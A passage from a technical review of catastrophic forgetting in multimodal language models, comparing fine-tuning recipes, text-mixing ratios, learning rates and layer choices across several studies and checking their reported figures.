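They also conclude that instruction-tuned language models forget less, but the instruction-tuned Pythia had less to lose. It scored 33.8% on Lambada before image training, against 49.0% for the ordinary version of the same size. After image training, it scored 34.8% and the ordinary version scored 40.9%, which was still higher. The 7-billion-parameter pair contradicts the conclusion, since Vicuna, an instruction-tuned LLaMA 2, lost two points on Lambada and LLaMA 2 lost none.

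### Continual-learning methods as a remedy

Srivastava and colleagues treated image training as a second task after language and compared five continual-learning methods. These included LLaVA's ordinary fine-tuning, used as the baseline, and LoRA.

Soft targets change the goal of training. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the correct token a target probability of 1 and every other token a target of 0. With a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, soft targets use

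$$y_{\text{correct}} = 1-\alpha, \qquad y_{\text{other}} = \frac{\alpha}{N-1}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$, raising the correct token's probability above 0.99 does not lower the loss, and training no longer drives the other tokens' probabilities to zero. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that keeping these small probabilities protects the model's ability to generate text.

The fourth method, mSGM, combines soft targets with LoRA. The fifth is replay, which mixes in 1% of the examples from earlier tasks. The experiments used replay only for sequences of visual tasks and never replayed the pre-training text, because developers often keep it private.

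The next table shows the main comparison, which uses the smallest Pythia model. The language and vision scores are harmonic means over several tests, so the lowest test score affects each mean most.

| Method | Language score | Language loss | Vision score | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 32.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 30.3 |
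| LoRA | 30.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 29.0 |
| mSGM | 29.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 28.4 |
| Soft targets | 29.8 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 32.7 |

Soft targets gave the best combination of language and vision results, losing 64% less language performance than ordinary fine-tuning and doing better on vision. LoRA and mSGM lost slightly less language performance, although the paper reports that soft targets forgot the least. The vision score doubled largely because it is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. Accuracy at reading text in pictures rose from 2.4% to 6.9% in one version of that test, while the ordinary average over the four vision tests rose from 14.7% to 17.8%.

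Srivastava and colleagues claim a reduction in language loss of "up to 15%" in their abstract, which they kept in the version published in 2026. This figure may refer to the five points that soft targets saved, which are 15% of the original language score. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the best method scored 8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on generation and 2 points higher on understanding, with almost the same vision accuracy.

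These results depend heavily on the settings. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the vision score was 1.6, and with $\alpha = 0.001$ it was 3.5. One LoRA configuration lost 11.6 points on language, more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Srivastava and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they report, which probably inflates the best results.

Soft targets also failed when the visual tasks came one after another. Srivastava and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia on general instructions, then on answering questions about photographs, reading text in images, and locating objects. By the end, the model had lost 10.9 points on language tasks with soft targets and 7.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. The best method, mSGM with replay, lost 2.8. Its vision score was 10.2, against 0.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because it scored 4.3% instead of zero on the last task. Ordinary fine-tuning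 still did better on VQAv2, with 46.8% against 39.7%.

### How much text to mix in

Developers more often prevent the loss by continuing to train on text alongside the images. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured how much text this takes. They trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on text, then continued with different mixtures of text and images. If $R$ is the share of image-and-text data in the mixture, the lasting increase in the model's loss on ordinary text is about

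$$\Delta L = B\,\frac{kR}{kR + (1-R)}.$$

For images with short captions, they estimate $B = 0.741$ and $k = 0.105$ in a 300-million-parameter model. With these values, training on a mixture that is half text adds 0.07 to the loss, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 7%. With only 20% text, the loss rises by 0.22 and the probability falls by about 20%. Cutting text from half the mixture to a fifth raises the loss more than cutting it from all to half. With no text at all, language ability collapses and the formula no longer fits.

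How much the model loses also depends on the kind of image data. Web documents that mix pictures with text resemble the original training text more than captions do. For these documents $B$ is only 0.182, so even training on them alone would do limited damage.

A modest share of text-only training data may not be enough to preserve a model's language ability. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) added text-only instructions to the training of Basque multimodal models, until they made up 17% of the 173,000 examples. The models lost less of their ability with Basque text, but still did considerably worse on it than the original language models. The added text also improved their answers about images, so including text need not weaken a model's performance on vision tasks.

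*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly documented Swiss family of models that used far more text. Xu and colleagues continued training their earlier text-only models on images, audio and text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, text made up 41% of the first stage and 66% of the second. The model lost about two points on general text tests in the first stage and recovered them by the second. Xu and colleagues cite similar experience elsewhere. DeepSeek-VL's developers kept at least 70% text to limit forgetting, and Kimi K2.5's developers saw text performance drop as soon as they added images, then slowly recover.

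Images may not be the main cause of such drops. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, the size of each update. Xu and colleagues raised the rate again to teach the new media, and they attribute most of the drop to this. However, the loss on text rose gradually when they trained on mixed data but not when the data were nearly all text, though those runs presumably raised the learning rate too. This suggests that the mixture itself caused some of the drop.

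They also discarded an early run that had accidentally left out high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code. Its average loss on text eventually recovered, but its test scores did not. The run also used twice the peak learning rate of Apertus 1.0, so the missing text may not be the only reason the scores stayed low. Whatever the cause, the run shows that a model can regain its average loss without regaining its abilities.

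The 70-billion-parameter Apertus lost visibly less, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its greater capacity. But its first training stage used 75% text and 12% image data, while the smaller model's used 41% and 46%, so the larger share of text and smaller share of images could explain the difference. Liew and colleagues found that the penalty on text barely changed with size in their smaller models. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored significantly lower on most text tests after ordinary image training, so size alone evidently doesn't protect a model, despite PaLM-E's trend.

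The same paper offers a different remedy from adding text. It first trains the vision encoder with a smaller stand-in for the language model, so the full model needs less adjustment when the encoder is joined to it. Llama trained this way scored 82.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 82.6% before training on images. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) instead averages the weights of a small multimodal model with those of a text-only one. Giving the text-only model a 0.3 share of the average helped preserve performance on a grammar test late in training.

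Developers can also include images from the start. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), models of up to 3 billion parameters received 250 billion tokens of text and between zero and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Their average accuracy on 16 text tests stayed about the same. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) likewise reports minimal harm when varied multimodal data equal the text in quantity. Both studies added images without reducing the text, but a developer with a fixed budget has to replace some text with images. In that case, Liew and colleagues find that mixing from the start preserves text ability better than adding images later.

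### Mathematics and other reasoning without images

Losses in general language ability do not show what happens to text-only reasoning. Neither Driess and colleagues nor Srivastava and colleagues tested mathematics in their language evaluations. A model could still resolve pronouns, which takes one short inference, while becoming worse at long derivations, especially after training on one-word answers.

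So far, studies that include mathematics have found little damage when text remains a large part of training. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models trained with images against matched models trained with the visual content removed. At every size, the two had similar average scores on 15 text tests, which covered subjects including mathematics, logic and coding. The models trained with images did somewhat better at coding. Both sets of models were trained on the captions, so the comparison cannot detect harm from the captions, which may be the larger part of the shift. An average over 15 tests could also hide a small loss in mathematics.

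Training on images may help with some kinds of reasoning in text. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, models trained with images did better on spatial problems posed entirely in words. The advantage was marginal in the smallest models and grew with model size.

When multimodal fine-tuning goes wrong, it may harm a model's ability to read images more than its ability to reason. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) presents the same problems as diagrams and as text with identical information. Fine-tuning on poor multimodal data lowered accuracy more on the diagrams than on the text. Much of the ability to solve the problems therefore survived, and a test with diagrams alone would have overstated the loss of reasoning.

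What the new training data contains also affects which text scores change. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The DPO models did better on MMLU, but the pattern differed on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The paper suggests that its multimodal data overlapped with MMLU's subjects, while the math in that data was mostly geometry, which GSM8K does not cover.

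Comparing a finished model with its predecessor shows little about what it lost by training on images. Apertus 1.5 beats Apertus 1.0 on nearly every test, but the 8-billion-parameter version was also trained on about 2.4 trillion more tokens of text before the developers lengthened its context. In the last stage of that extra training, they raised the share of mathematics in the text from about 8% to 20%. A text-only model with the same extra training might have reasoned even better.

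## Separating new images from new questions

When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on one dataset and tested it on another, the images and the class names changed together, so their results don't show which change caused the errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, varied the images and the questions separately. They argue that researchers have often overstated catastrophic forgetting in multimodal models, and that LoRA or a lower learning rate prevents nearly all of it. The one exception they report is that the fine-tuned model, when asked new questions about familiar images, tended to name the object instead of answering.

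### The four test conditions

Li and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet-VQA, a dataset they made by turning ImageNet into multiple-choice questions. Each example has a photograph, the question "What is the class of this image?" and four options, and the model must reply with a single letter. To make the wrong options plausible, they used CLIP to find the five incorrect class names that best matched the photograph, then picked three at random. They trained the model for one pass over about 1.28 million examples.

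They tested the model under four conditions.

| | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar question** | ImageNet validation set, ImageNetV2 | Flowers102, Caltech101, Stanford Cars |
| **New questions** | ImageWikiQA | MMMU, VMCBench |

ImageNetV2 is a later set of photographs similar to those in ImageNet. The three datasets of new images contain flowers, assorted objects and cars, and the question about each image is worded as it was in training. ImageWikiQA, from Zhang and colleagues' study of image classification, contains questions about facts related to the objects in ImageNet photographs. MMMU contains university-level questions, many of them about diagrams and charts. VMCBench contains other visual questions in multiple-choice form.

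"Familiar" and "new" refer only to the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B already answered 86.8% of the questions about flowers, objects and cars correctly, so it could already handle most of those images.

The two conditions with new questions, ImageWikiQA and MMMU, also differ in both their images and their questions. A question about where an animal lives has little in common with one about a circuit diagram, so a difference in results could come from either. Asking ImageWikiQA's kind of question about objects outside ImageNet would have separated the two effects.

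### Learning rate and the part trained

Li and colleagues compared seven recipes that differ in learning rate and in which part of the model is trained. The original model scored 80.11% on the ImageNet-VQA validation set. The last two columns show changes from the original model in percentage points.

| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet-VQA accuracy (%) | Familiar question, new images | New questions, new images |
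|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all weights | 1e-5 | 91.56 | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model, all weights | 1e-6 | 91.37 | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| Language model, LoRA | 1e-4 | 91.08 | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder | 1e-5 | 91.08 | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder | 1e-6 | 90.96 | −1.36 | +0.49 |
| Projector | 1e-5 | 89.68 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Projector | 1e-6 | 86.86 | +0.26 | +0.05 |

Reducing the language model's learning rate to a tenth lowered its score on the new task by 0.19 points and avoided almost all of the 33.64-point loss on MMMU and VMCBench. At the higher rate, the average on those two benchmarks fell from 61.82% to about 28%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low could mean either that the model had lost its knowledge or that it had stopped using the question to choose its answer letter.

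Training only the projector caused almost no forgetting, but the model also learned less. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier work with LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, training only the projector was enough to match CLIP. In Zhai and colleagues' runs, it did considerable damage after three passes over a small dataset.

This table changes the heading of the fourth column, which Li and colleagues label as new questions about familiar images. An earlier version of the work by Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, uses the same label. The label is almost certainly wrong, and the column holds the results for flowers, objects and cars. If the label were right, full training of the language model at 1e-6 would have improved ImageWikiQA by 1.06 points, but their text reports a fall of 10.40 points for the same recipe. Another of their tables shows accuracy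 for the familiar question on new images rising from 86.80% to 87.87%, which matches the 1.06 apart from rounding.

The corrected heading also fits the vision encoder's results better. Retraining the encoder on ImageNet at 1e-5 could well distort the features that distinguish one flower or car from another, which would explain the loss of 9.90 points. The error matters because the printed table seems to show that careful training protects the model in every condition, whereas the corrected table contains no ImageWikiQA results.

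### New questions about familiar images

ImageWikiQA's questions refer to whatever is in the photograph as "this object". For a photograph of a guinea pig, the question might be which region "this object" comes from, with South America, Africa, Asia and Australia as the options. Four people answered 96.5% of the questions correctly when Zhang and colleagues gave them the class names and Wikipedia pages.

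Full training of the language model at a learning rate of 1e-6 had barely affected scores on MMMU and VMCBench, but it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on ImageWikiQA from 53.35% to 42.95%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost more than a third of its margin over guessing. Li and colleagues report that accuracy also declined with LoRA.

They suspected that the model had learned to classify any ImageNet-like photograph, whatever the question. To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the correct name of the object. In the guinea pig example, "Asia" might become "guinea pig", which is true of the picture but doesn't answer the question.

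| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Original options (%) | Object's name among the wrong options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.25 | 42.05 |
| After fine-tuning | 42.95 | 5.55 |

(The paper gives the first score as both 53.35% and 53.25%.) The object's name also misled the original model, causing it to lose about a fifth of its correct answers. After fine-tuning, the model lost 87% of its correct answers this way.

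If the model had only forgotten where guinea pigs come from, it would have guessed and been right about a quarter of the time. A score of 5.55% means it systematically preferred a wrong option, and Li and colleagues found that it chose the object's name much more often after fine-tuning. It had to recognise the object to do this, so its perception still worked. It failed at the next step, getting from the object to the fact about it. The fine-tuning data had rewarded it for stopping at the name.

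Li and colleagues call this task-specific overfitting and conclude that the model ignored the prompt rather than losing knowledge. The evidence that it ignored the prompt is strong, but whether it also lost knowledge is less certain, because accuracy also fell by 10 points on the ordinary ImageWikiQA options, which don't usually include the object's name. The model may have picked the option most closely associated with the name, or it may have become worse at recalling facts. Here too, a text-only version of the questions would help to show which.

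The same habit could explain why LLaVA-1.5 did worse on ImageWikiQA after Zhang and colleagues trained it on ImageNet alone. They had proposed that the model suffered a general loss of ability. The class-name test in the later study, which Zhang and two of those colleagues also worked on, offers a more specific explanation.

### Mixing in other instruction data

If the habit comes from seeing one question over and over, adding other questions to the training data should weaken it. Li and colleagues replaced half of the ImageNet-VQA examples with data from one of three sources, keeping the total amount of training the same. For comparison, they also trained a model on the remaining ImageNet-VQA examples alone.

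Training on Flowers102 improved performance on ImageWikiQA only slightly. Its images were new, but the task was still classification. OCR-VQA, whose questions are about text in images, helped more, and LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, the most varied of the three sources, helped most. Even without new questions about ImageNet photographs, training on other questions about other images was enough to make the model attend more closely to what it was asked.

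They then varied the share of LLaVA data from zero to 70%. ImageWikiQA accuracy improved markedly as the share rose to 50%, while ImageNet-VQA accuracy stayed within about a point of its level after training on ImageNet alone. Raising the share from 50% to 70% brought no further gain.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of tasks. Their comparison of the three sources supports this, but LLaVA's data probably also contain questions closer to ImageWikiQA's than the other two sources do, and practice on such questions could explain part of the advantage. The experiment does show that replay doesn't require the model's own training data, which is useful because many developers release a model's weights without that data. Zhang and colleagues had mixed in the same examples on which LLaVA-1.5 was originally tuned, whereas for Qwen2.5-VL these examples came from another model's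 developers.

Finding the right proportion can be expensive. *Finetune Once* (2025), on text-only models, reports that mixing gives the best balance between a specialised subject and general ability, but that the best ratio differs between subjects and takes repeated trials to find. If a developer tries every ratio from one to $N$ parts general data for each part of specialised data, the trials together process

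$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(1+n)$$

times the specialised dataset. For $N=5$, that is 20 times the original amount.

Training on a variety of new tasks doesn't guarantee protection against forgetting either. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on all of the study's tasks together lowered a multimodal model's score by 14.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a hard text-only test of academic knowledge, and by 4.3 points on MMMU. The training data covered only the new tasks, with no general instruction data added to preserve older abilities.

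### Other models and subjects

Full training at 1e-6 gave similar results on a larger Qwen model and somewhat worse ones on LLaVA-1.5. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-VQA.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-VQA | 80.11 → 91.37 | 83.20 → 92.66 | 65.53 → 91.43 |
| Familiar question, new images | 86.80 → 87.87 | 90.35 → 91.24 | 66.44 → 70.05 |
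| New questions, new images | 61.82 → 60.31 | 62.57 → 62.62 | 41.45 → 37.73 |

LLaVA-1.5 lost 3.72 points on the new questions about new images, more than a fifth of its initial margin of about 16 points above guessing. It also had the most to learn about ImageNet, so it may have had to change more than the other models.

Two other datasets contain images very unlike everyday photographs. BSCCM has microscope images of white blood cells, and PitVis has frames from videos of pituitary surgery, where the model must identify the instrument. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. After 20,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 18.15% to 84.34% on the blood cells and from 25.61% to 51.33% on the instruments. The average on MMMU and VMCBench fell by less than a point in both cases, compared with 2.34 points after the same number of steps on ImageNet.

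Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on smaller portions of ImageNet-VQA. About 3,200 examples raised its accuracy to 82.03% at the lower learning rate and 81.82% at the higher one, and about 32,000 raised it to roughly 87% at either rate. They present these results as evidence that their findings hold when data are scarce. However, the results measure accuracy only on the new task, so they show that the model can learn from a small dataset at a low rate, but not how much it forgets.

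### What multiple-choice tests can miss

Nearly all of these tests ask the model to choose among lettered options, as it did throughout fine-tuning, so a model that could no longer write a sentence could still do well. The tests would mostly not detect the failures that Zhai and colleagues observed in LLaVA, such as the answer "The airplane is 8". A single letter also doesn't show whether the model can still write a chain of thought, and the ability to produce long derivations may decline before the ability to choose an option does.

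In one run reported in the appendix, Li and colleagues trained on open-ended answers, fine-tuning all of Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 80,000 steps on PathVQA, which contains questions about pathology images. Accuracy fell from 48.44% to 45.00% on MMMU's validation set and from 75.20% to 74.20% on VMCBench, but rose slightly on MMMU's smaller development set. This is mild forgetting, but the tests were again mostly multiple choice. The run therefore extends the claim to open-ended training data without showing how well the model still answers open-ended questions.

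The main experiments also use only one classification task and models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues, however, extend their argument to training on five subjects in sequence, where simple recipes were competitive with specialised methods.

### Evidence from other fine-tuning studies

The closest independent support comes from text-only models. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared fine-tuning runs that had similar success on a new task. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but kept the average score on earlier abilities 9.27 points higher. Smaller batches help because they allow more updates per pass through the data, which compensates for the smaller updates.

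Joshi and colleagues argue that developers usually choose settings by the new task alone and thereby select runs that forget heavily. They propose choosing the settings that maximise

$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R,$$

where $\Delta_L$ is the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_R$ is the change in average accuracy on earlier abilities. Applied to Li and colleagues' results, with MMMU and VMCBench as the earlier abilities, $U$ is −22.2 for full training of the language model at 1e-5 and +9.8 at 1e-6. With ImageWikiQA as the earlier ability instead, the run at 1e-6 gains 11.3 points and loses 10.4, so $U$ is only about 0.9. The same run looks excellent or nearly worthless depending on which old ability the developer decided to test.

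A low learning rate doesn't always help. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a text-only model, on worked reasoning for one pass through the data. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5e-5 and to 40.5% at 1e-5. A second pass at 1e-5 raised its MMLU-Pro score from 58.6% to 69.4%, above the original 61.8%, but left IFEval at 41.6%. At the lower rate, the model had evidently not learned enough after one pass to reason well on other subjects, but it had already lost much of its ability to follow instructions.

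Instruction-following seems particularly vulnerable to forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of text-only models lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. In one case, correct answers to math problems rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about answer format. As with the guinea pig, the model improved at the practised part of the task but no longer followed the rest of the prompt.

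Other work on multimodal models gives mixed support for limiting which weights change. In *VLA-GSE* (2026), full fine-tuning for robot control consistently lowered scores on general image tests, while a Qwen3-VL-4B model trained with LoRA stayed close to the original. But in *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), a Qwen model used LoRA to learn one medical dataset and then PathVQA, and its accuracy on the first dataset dropped by more than 50%. That study measured a recently learned skill, which may be more fragile than the broad abilities Li and colleagues tested after their PathVQA run. It also proposes a competing method, for which it reports a loss of only 5%, so the researchers had little reason to find the best settings for LoRA.

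*Model-Dowser* (2026) reports severe forgetting in two multimodal models, LLaVA and NVILA, when fine-tuning extends to deeper layers of the language model. Li and colleagues trained every layer of their language model and saw little forgetting at a learning rate of 1e-6, but a great deal at 1e-5. Both results can be right if the learning rates in the two studies differed enough. A comparison of methods for reducing forgetting would therefore need to tune the learning rate for the ordinary fine-tuning baseline too.

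Robot models offer some further support. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) attributes this resistance largely to pre-training and finds that a small amount of replay is enough. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports less than 2% forgetting when such models learn tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning. Both papers measure whether a robot can still carry out earlier tasks, not whether a model still answers the question it was asked about a picture.

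## Skills and domains taught one after another

A deployed model may need many updates, and each can damage both its original skills and those added by earlier updates. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, taught multimodal models five skills in sequence. Much of what a model seemed to lose while learning one skill returned when it learned another.

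### Five skills and eight held-out benchmarks

The skills were identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about pathology images, reading text in photographs, and telling the time from analogue clocks. The training sets ranged from about 6,000 bird photographs to 36,000 counting examples. Each model made one pass through each set, without replay.

After every stage, Zhu and colleagues tested all five skills and eight benchmarks that were not part of the training, covering science diagrams, charts, documents, infographics, everyday scenes and general visual questions. The table shows percentage scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision. In the first four rows they trained the whole language model, and in the last row only its self-attention matrices.

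| Test | Before | After birds | After counting | After pathology | After text | After clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out average | 76.4 | 76.3 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes, held out) | 66.4 | 67.5 | 46.4 | 63.5 | 67.2 | 59.0 |
| Reading text | 76.0 | 76.6 | 60.5 | 74.7 | 79.6 | 71.2 |
| Counting | 52.4 | 54.3 | 70.2 | 62.2 | 63.3 | 56.6 |
| Held-out average, attention only | 76.4 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 76.5 |

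Training on counting lowered the model's held-out average by about ten points, and training on pathology then restored eight of them. Text reading also recovered from 60.5% to 74.7% during the pathology stage, before the model had trained on text reading. Pathology questions are unlikely to teach a model to read text, so most of the ability must have survived the counting stage. Counting did not recover in the same way, and by the end the model had lost most of its gain in that skill.

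In *MLLM-CL*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recorded a more extreme case with LLaVA-1.5. The model scored 31.1% on a text-reading benchmark after training on that skill. Its score then fell to 2.1% after training on mathematics, rose to 29.0% after training on visual perception (mostly counting), and fell to 10.8% after training on screenshots of apps and websites.

Because scores fall and recover, the final result depends on which skill is taught last. In the order shown above, the held-out average ended 9.5 points below its starting value. For the same kind of training, Zhu and colleagues report a loss of 23.3 points as their main figure, averaged over three orders, so the other two orders must have lost about 30 points on average. One of those orders ends with counting, so the model was probably at its worst when it took the final test.

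### A bias towards numbers

Zhu and colleagues suspected that counting had made the model favour numbers whatever the request. To test this, they asked for captions of 100 ordinary images and measured how close the model came to writing a number at each step. Their measure, numeric-token bias, is

$$\mathrm{NTB}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal{B}}\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{y}|}\max_{v\in C}\,p_\theta(v\mid \hat{y}_{<j},I),$$

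where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images, $\hat{y}$ is the caption the model writes for image $I$, and $C$ is a list of 38 digits and number words. If a caption has ten tokens, and the likeliest number has a probability of 0.5 at one position and zero elsewhere, its bias is 0.05.

Training the whole language model on counting raised the bias sharply, while training only self-attention left it near its original level. Across methods and training steps, the rank correlation between the bias and the held-out score was −0.84. This correlation alone is weak evidence of causation, because many of the measurements come from successive points in the same runs, where both quantities change as training continues.

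The pathology stage provides better evidence, because the bias fell again as the held-out scores recovered. The captions changed too. For a picture of knitted boots, one model first wrote "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After training on counting, it wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." After training on pathology, it returned to an ordinary description. The model recognised the boots at every stage, so the change was mainly in the kind of sentence it produced.

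The held-out average remained two points below its original value after training on pathology. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pathology data introduced its own smaller biases, but they did not measure these, and the model may also have lost some knowledge. The probe uses captions, while the held-out benchmarks consist of questions, so it does not show how many of the wrong answers on those benchmarks were misplaced numbers.

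### Training only part of each layer

Each layer of the language model has two main parts. Self-attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens and on the image. Three of its matrices determine where to look and what to copy, and a fourth adds the result to the token's running vector. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each vector $x$ separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot(xW_{\text{up}})\big)W_{\text{down}}.$$

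Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices determine which features are active and how strongly. The down matrix then converts each active feature into a change in the running vector, which the model eventually uses to choose the next token.

Zhu and colleagues' first recipe trains only the four self-attention matrices in every layer. The second trains only the gate and up matrices and freezes the down matrix, so training can change when a feature becomes active but not the direction in which it moves the running vector.

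The table gives the average gain on each skill right after its training, followed by the change in the held-out average at the end of the sequence, both in percentage points. The LLaVA-OneVision results are averages over three training orders, and the others come from one.

| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT (8B) | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
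| Self-attention only | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| Whole MLP | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLP gate and up only | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

Training only self-attention caused the smallest drop in held-out performance in all three models. The gate-and-up recipe learned more on LLaVA-OneVision with only slightly more forgetting, but it had no advantage on LLaVA-NeXT. Both recipes also reduced forgetting of the newly taught skills. By the end of training on LLaVA-OneVision, earlier skills had lost an average of 2.3 points with self-attention training and 4.2 with gate-and-up training, compared with 23.5 when the whole language model was trained.

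The number of trainable weights doesn't explain these results by itself. The gate and up projections contain 3.8 billion weights, and the self-attention layers contain 0.8 billion. The vision encoder has about 0.4 billion, yet training it lowered the held-out average by 10.8 points and improved the new skills by 9.6.

Forgetting also depends on which layers are trained. Most of the shift in output came from the MLPs in the last few layers. When Zhu and colleagues froze the last five of the 28 layers and trained the rest of the language model, the model learned about as well as before and forgot much less. This fits the *Model-Dowser* results on deeper layers.

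The researchers say they first noticed the recovery and the stability of self-attention training, then devised the number probe and the gate-and-up recipe to test their explanation. Two successful predictions make the explanation more convincing than if they had fitted it to the results afterwards.

Further support comes from an older method called learning without forgetting. It adds a penalty to the training loss for the KL divergence between the model's output and that of its previous version:

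$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{previous}}\|p_{\text{current}}).$$

With the whole MLP trained in the original order, this penalty raised the final held-out average from 72.8% to 75.9%, while the average over the five skills fell only from 72.0% to 71.0%. Limiting the change in output prevented most of the drop in held-out performance, even though the same weights could still change. However, the method needs a second copy of the model during training and cut training speed from 1.44 to 0.81 examples per second.

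LoRA had lower final averages than self-attention training, with 60.8% against 66.6% on the five skills and 72.2% against 76.5% on the held-out benchmarks. But LoRA was applied only to the MLP layers, so the difference could come from which layers were trained rather than from LoRA itself. The learning rate may also have exaggerated the damage from training the whole language model. It was 5e-6 for LLaVA-OneVision and 2e-5 for Qwen2.5-VL, both above the 1e-6 at which Li and colleagues found little forgetting on new images.

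### Five domains and two simple methods

In their MLLM-CL benchmark, Zhao and colleagues train LLaVA-1.5 on satellite images, medicine (pathology questions), driving, science and finance (questions about stock charts), in that order. The training sets contain about 23,000 to 60,000 examples each, and the test questions come from the same datasets.

Li and colleagues tried two simple methods on this benchmark. IncLoRA trains a new LoRA module for each domain and merges it into the model before the next domain. SeqFull uses full fine-tuning on each domain in turn at a learning rate of 1e-6. In *KeepLoRA*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran other methods on the same five domains. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on the last domain, and "replay" marks methods that kept 20 examples from each earlier domain.

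| Method and source of the scores | Satellite | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 15.6 | 35.6 | 62.6 | 34.9 |
| LoRA, Zhao and colleagues | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.8 | 18.7 | 70.4 | 28.5 |
| LoRA, Luo and colleagues | 69.3 | 44.3 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 88.4 | 54.5 |
| O-LoRA, Zhao and colleagues | 62.7 | 35.2 | 16.9 | 34.4 | 92.2 | 48.3 |
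| O-LoRA, Luo and colleagues | 72.3 | 46.9 | 31.6 | 41.5 | 88.1 | 56.1 |
| SEFE, Luo and colleagues | 77.1 | 50.9 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 88.4 | 59.9 |
| KeepLoRA, Luo and colleagues | 78.8 | 54.3 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 89.3 | 64.4 |
| IncLoRA, Li and colleagues | 77.2 | 59.0 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 90.2 | 65.1 |
| SeqFull, Li and colleagues | 79.1 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 91.3 | 66.9 |
| O-LoRA with replay, Zhao and colleagues | 76.2 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 90.2 | 59.4 |
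| MR-LoRA with router examples, Zhao and colleagues | 79.9 | 62.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 89.7 | 67.3 |
| SeqFull with replay, Li and colleagues | 78.9 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 91.2 | 67.2 |

(Li and colleagues print 67.4 as the mean for SeqFull without replay, but their five scores average 66.9.)

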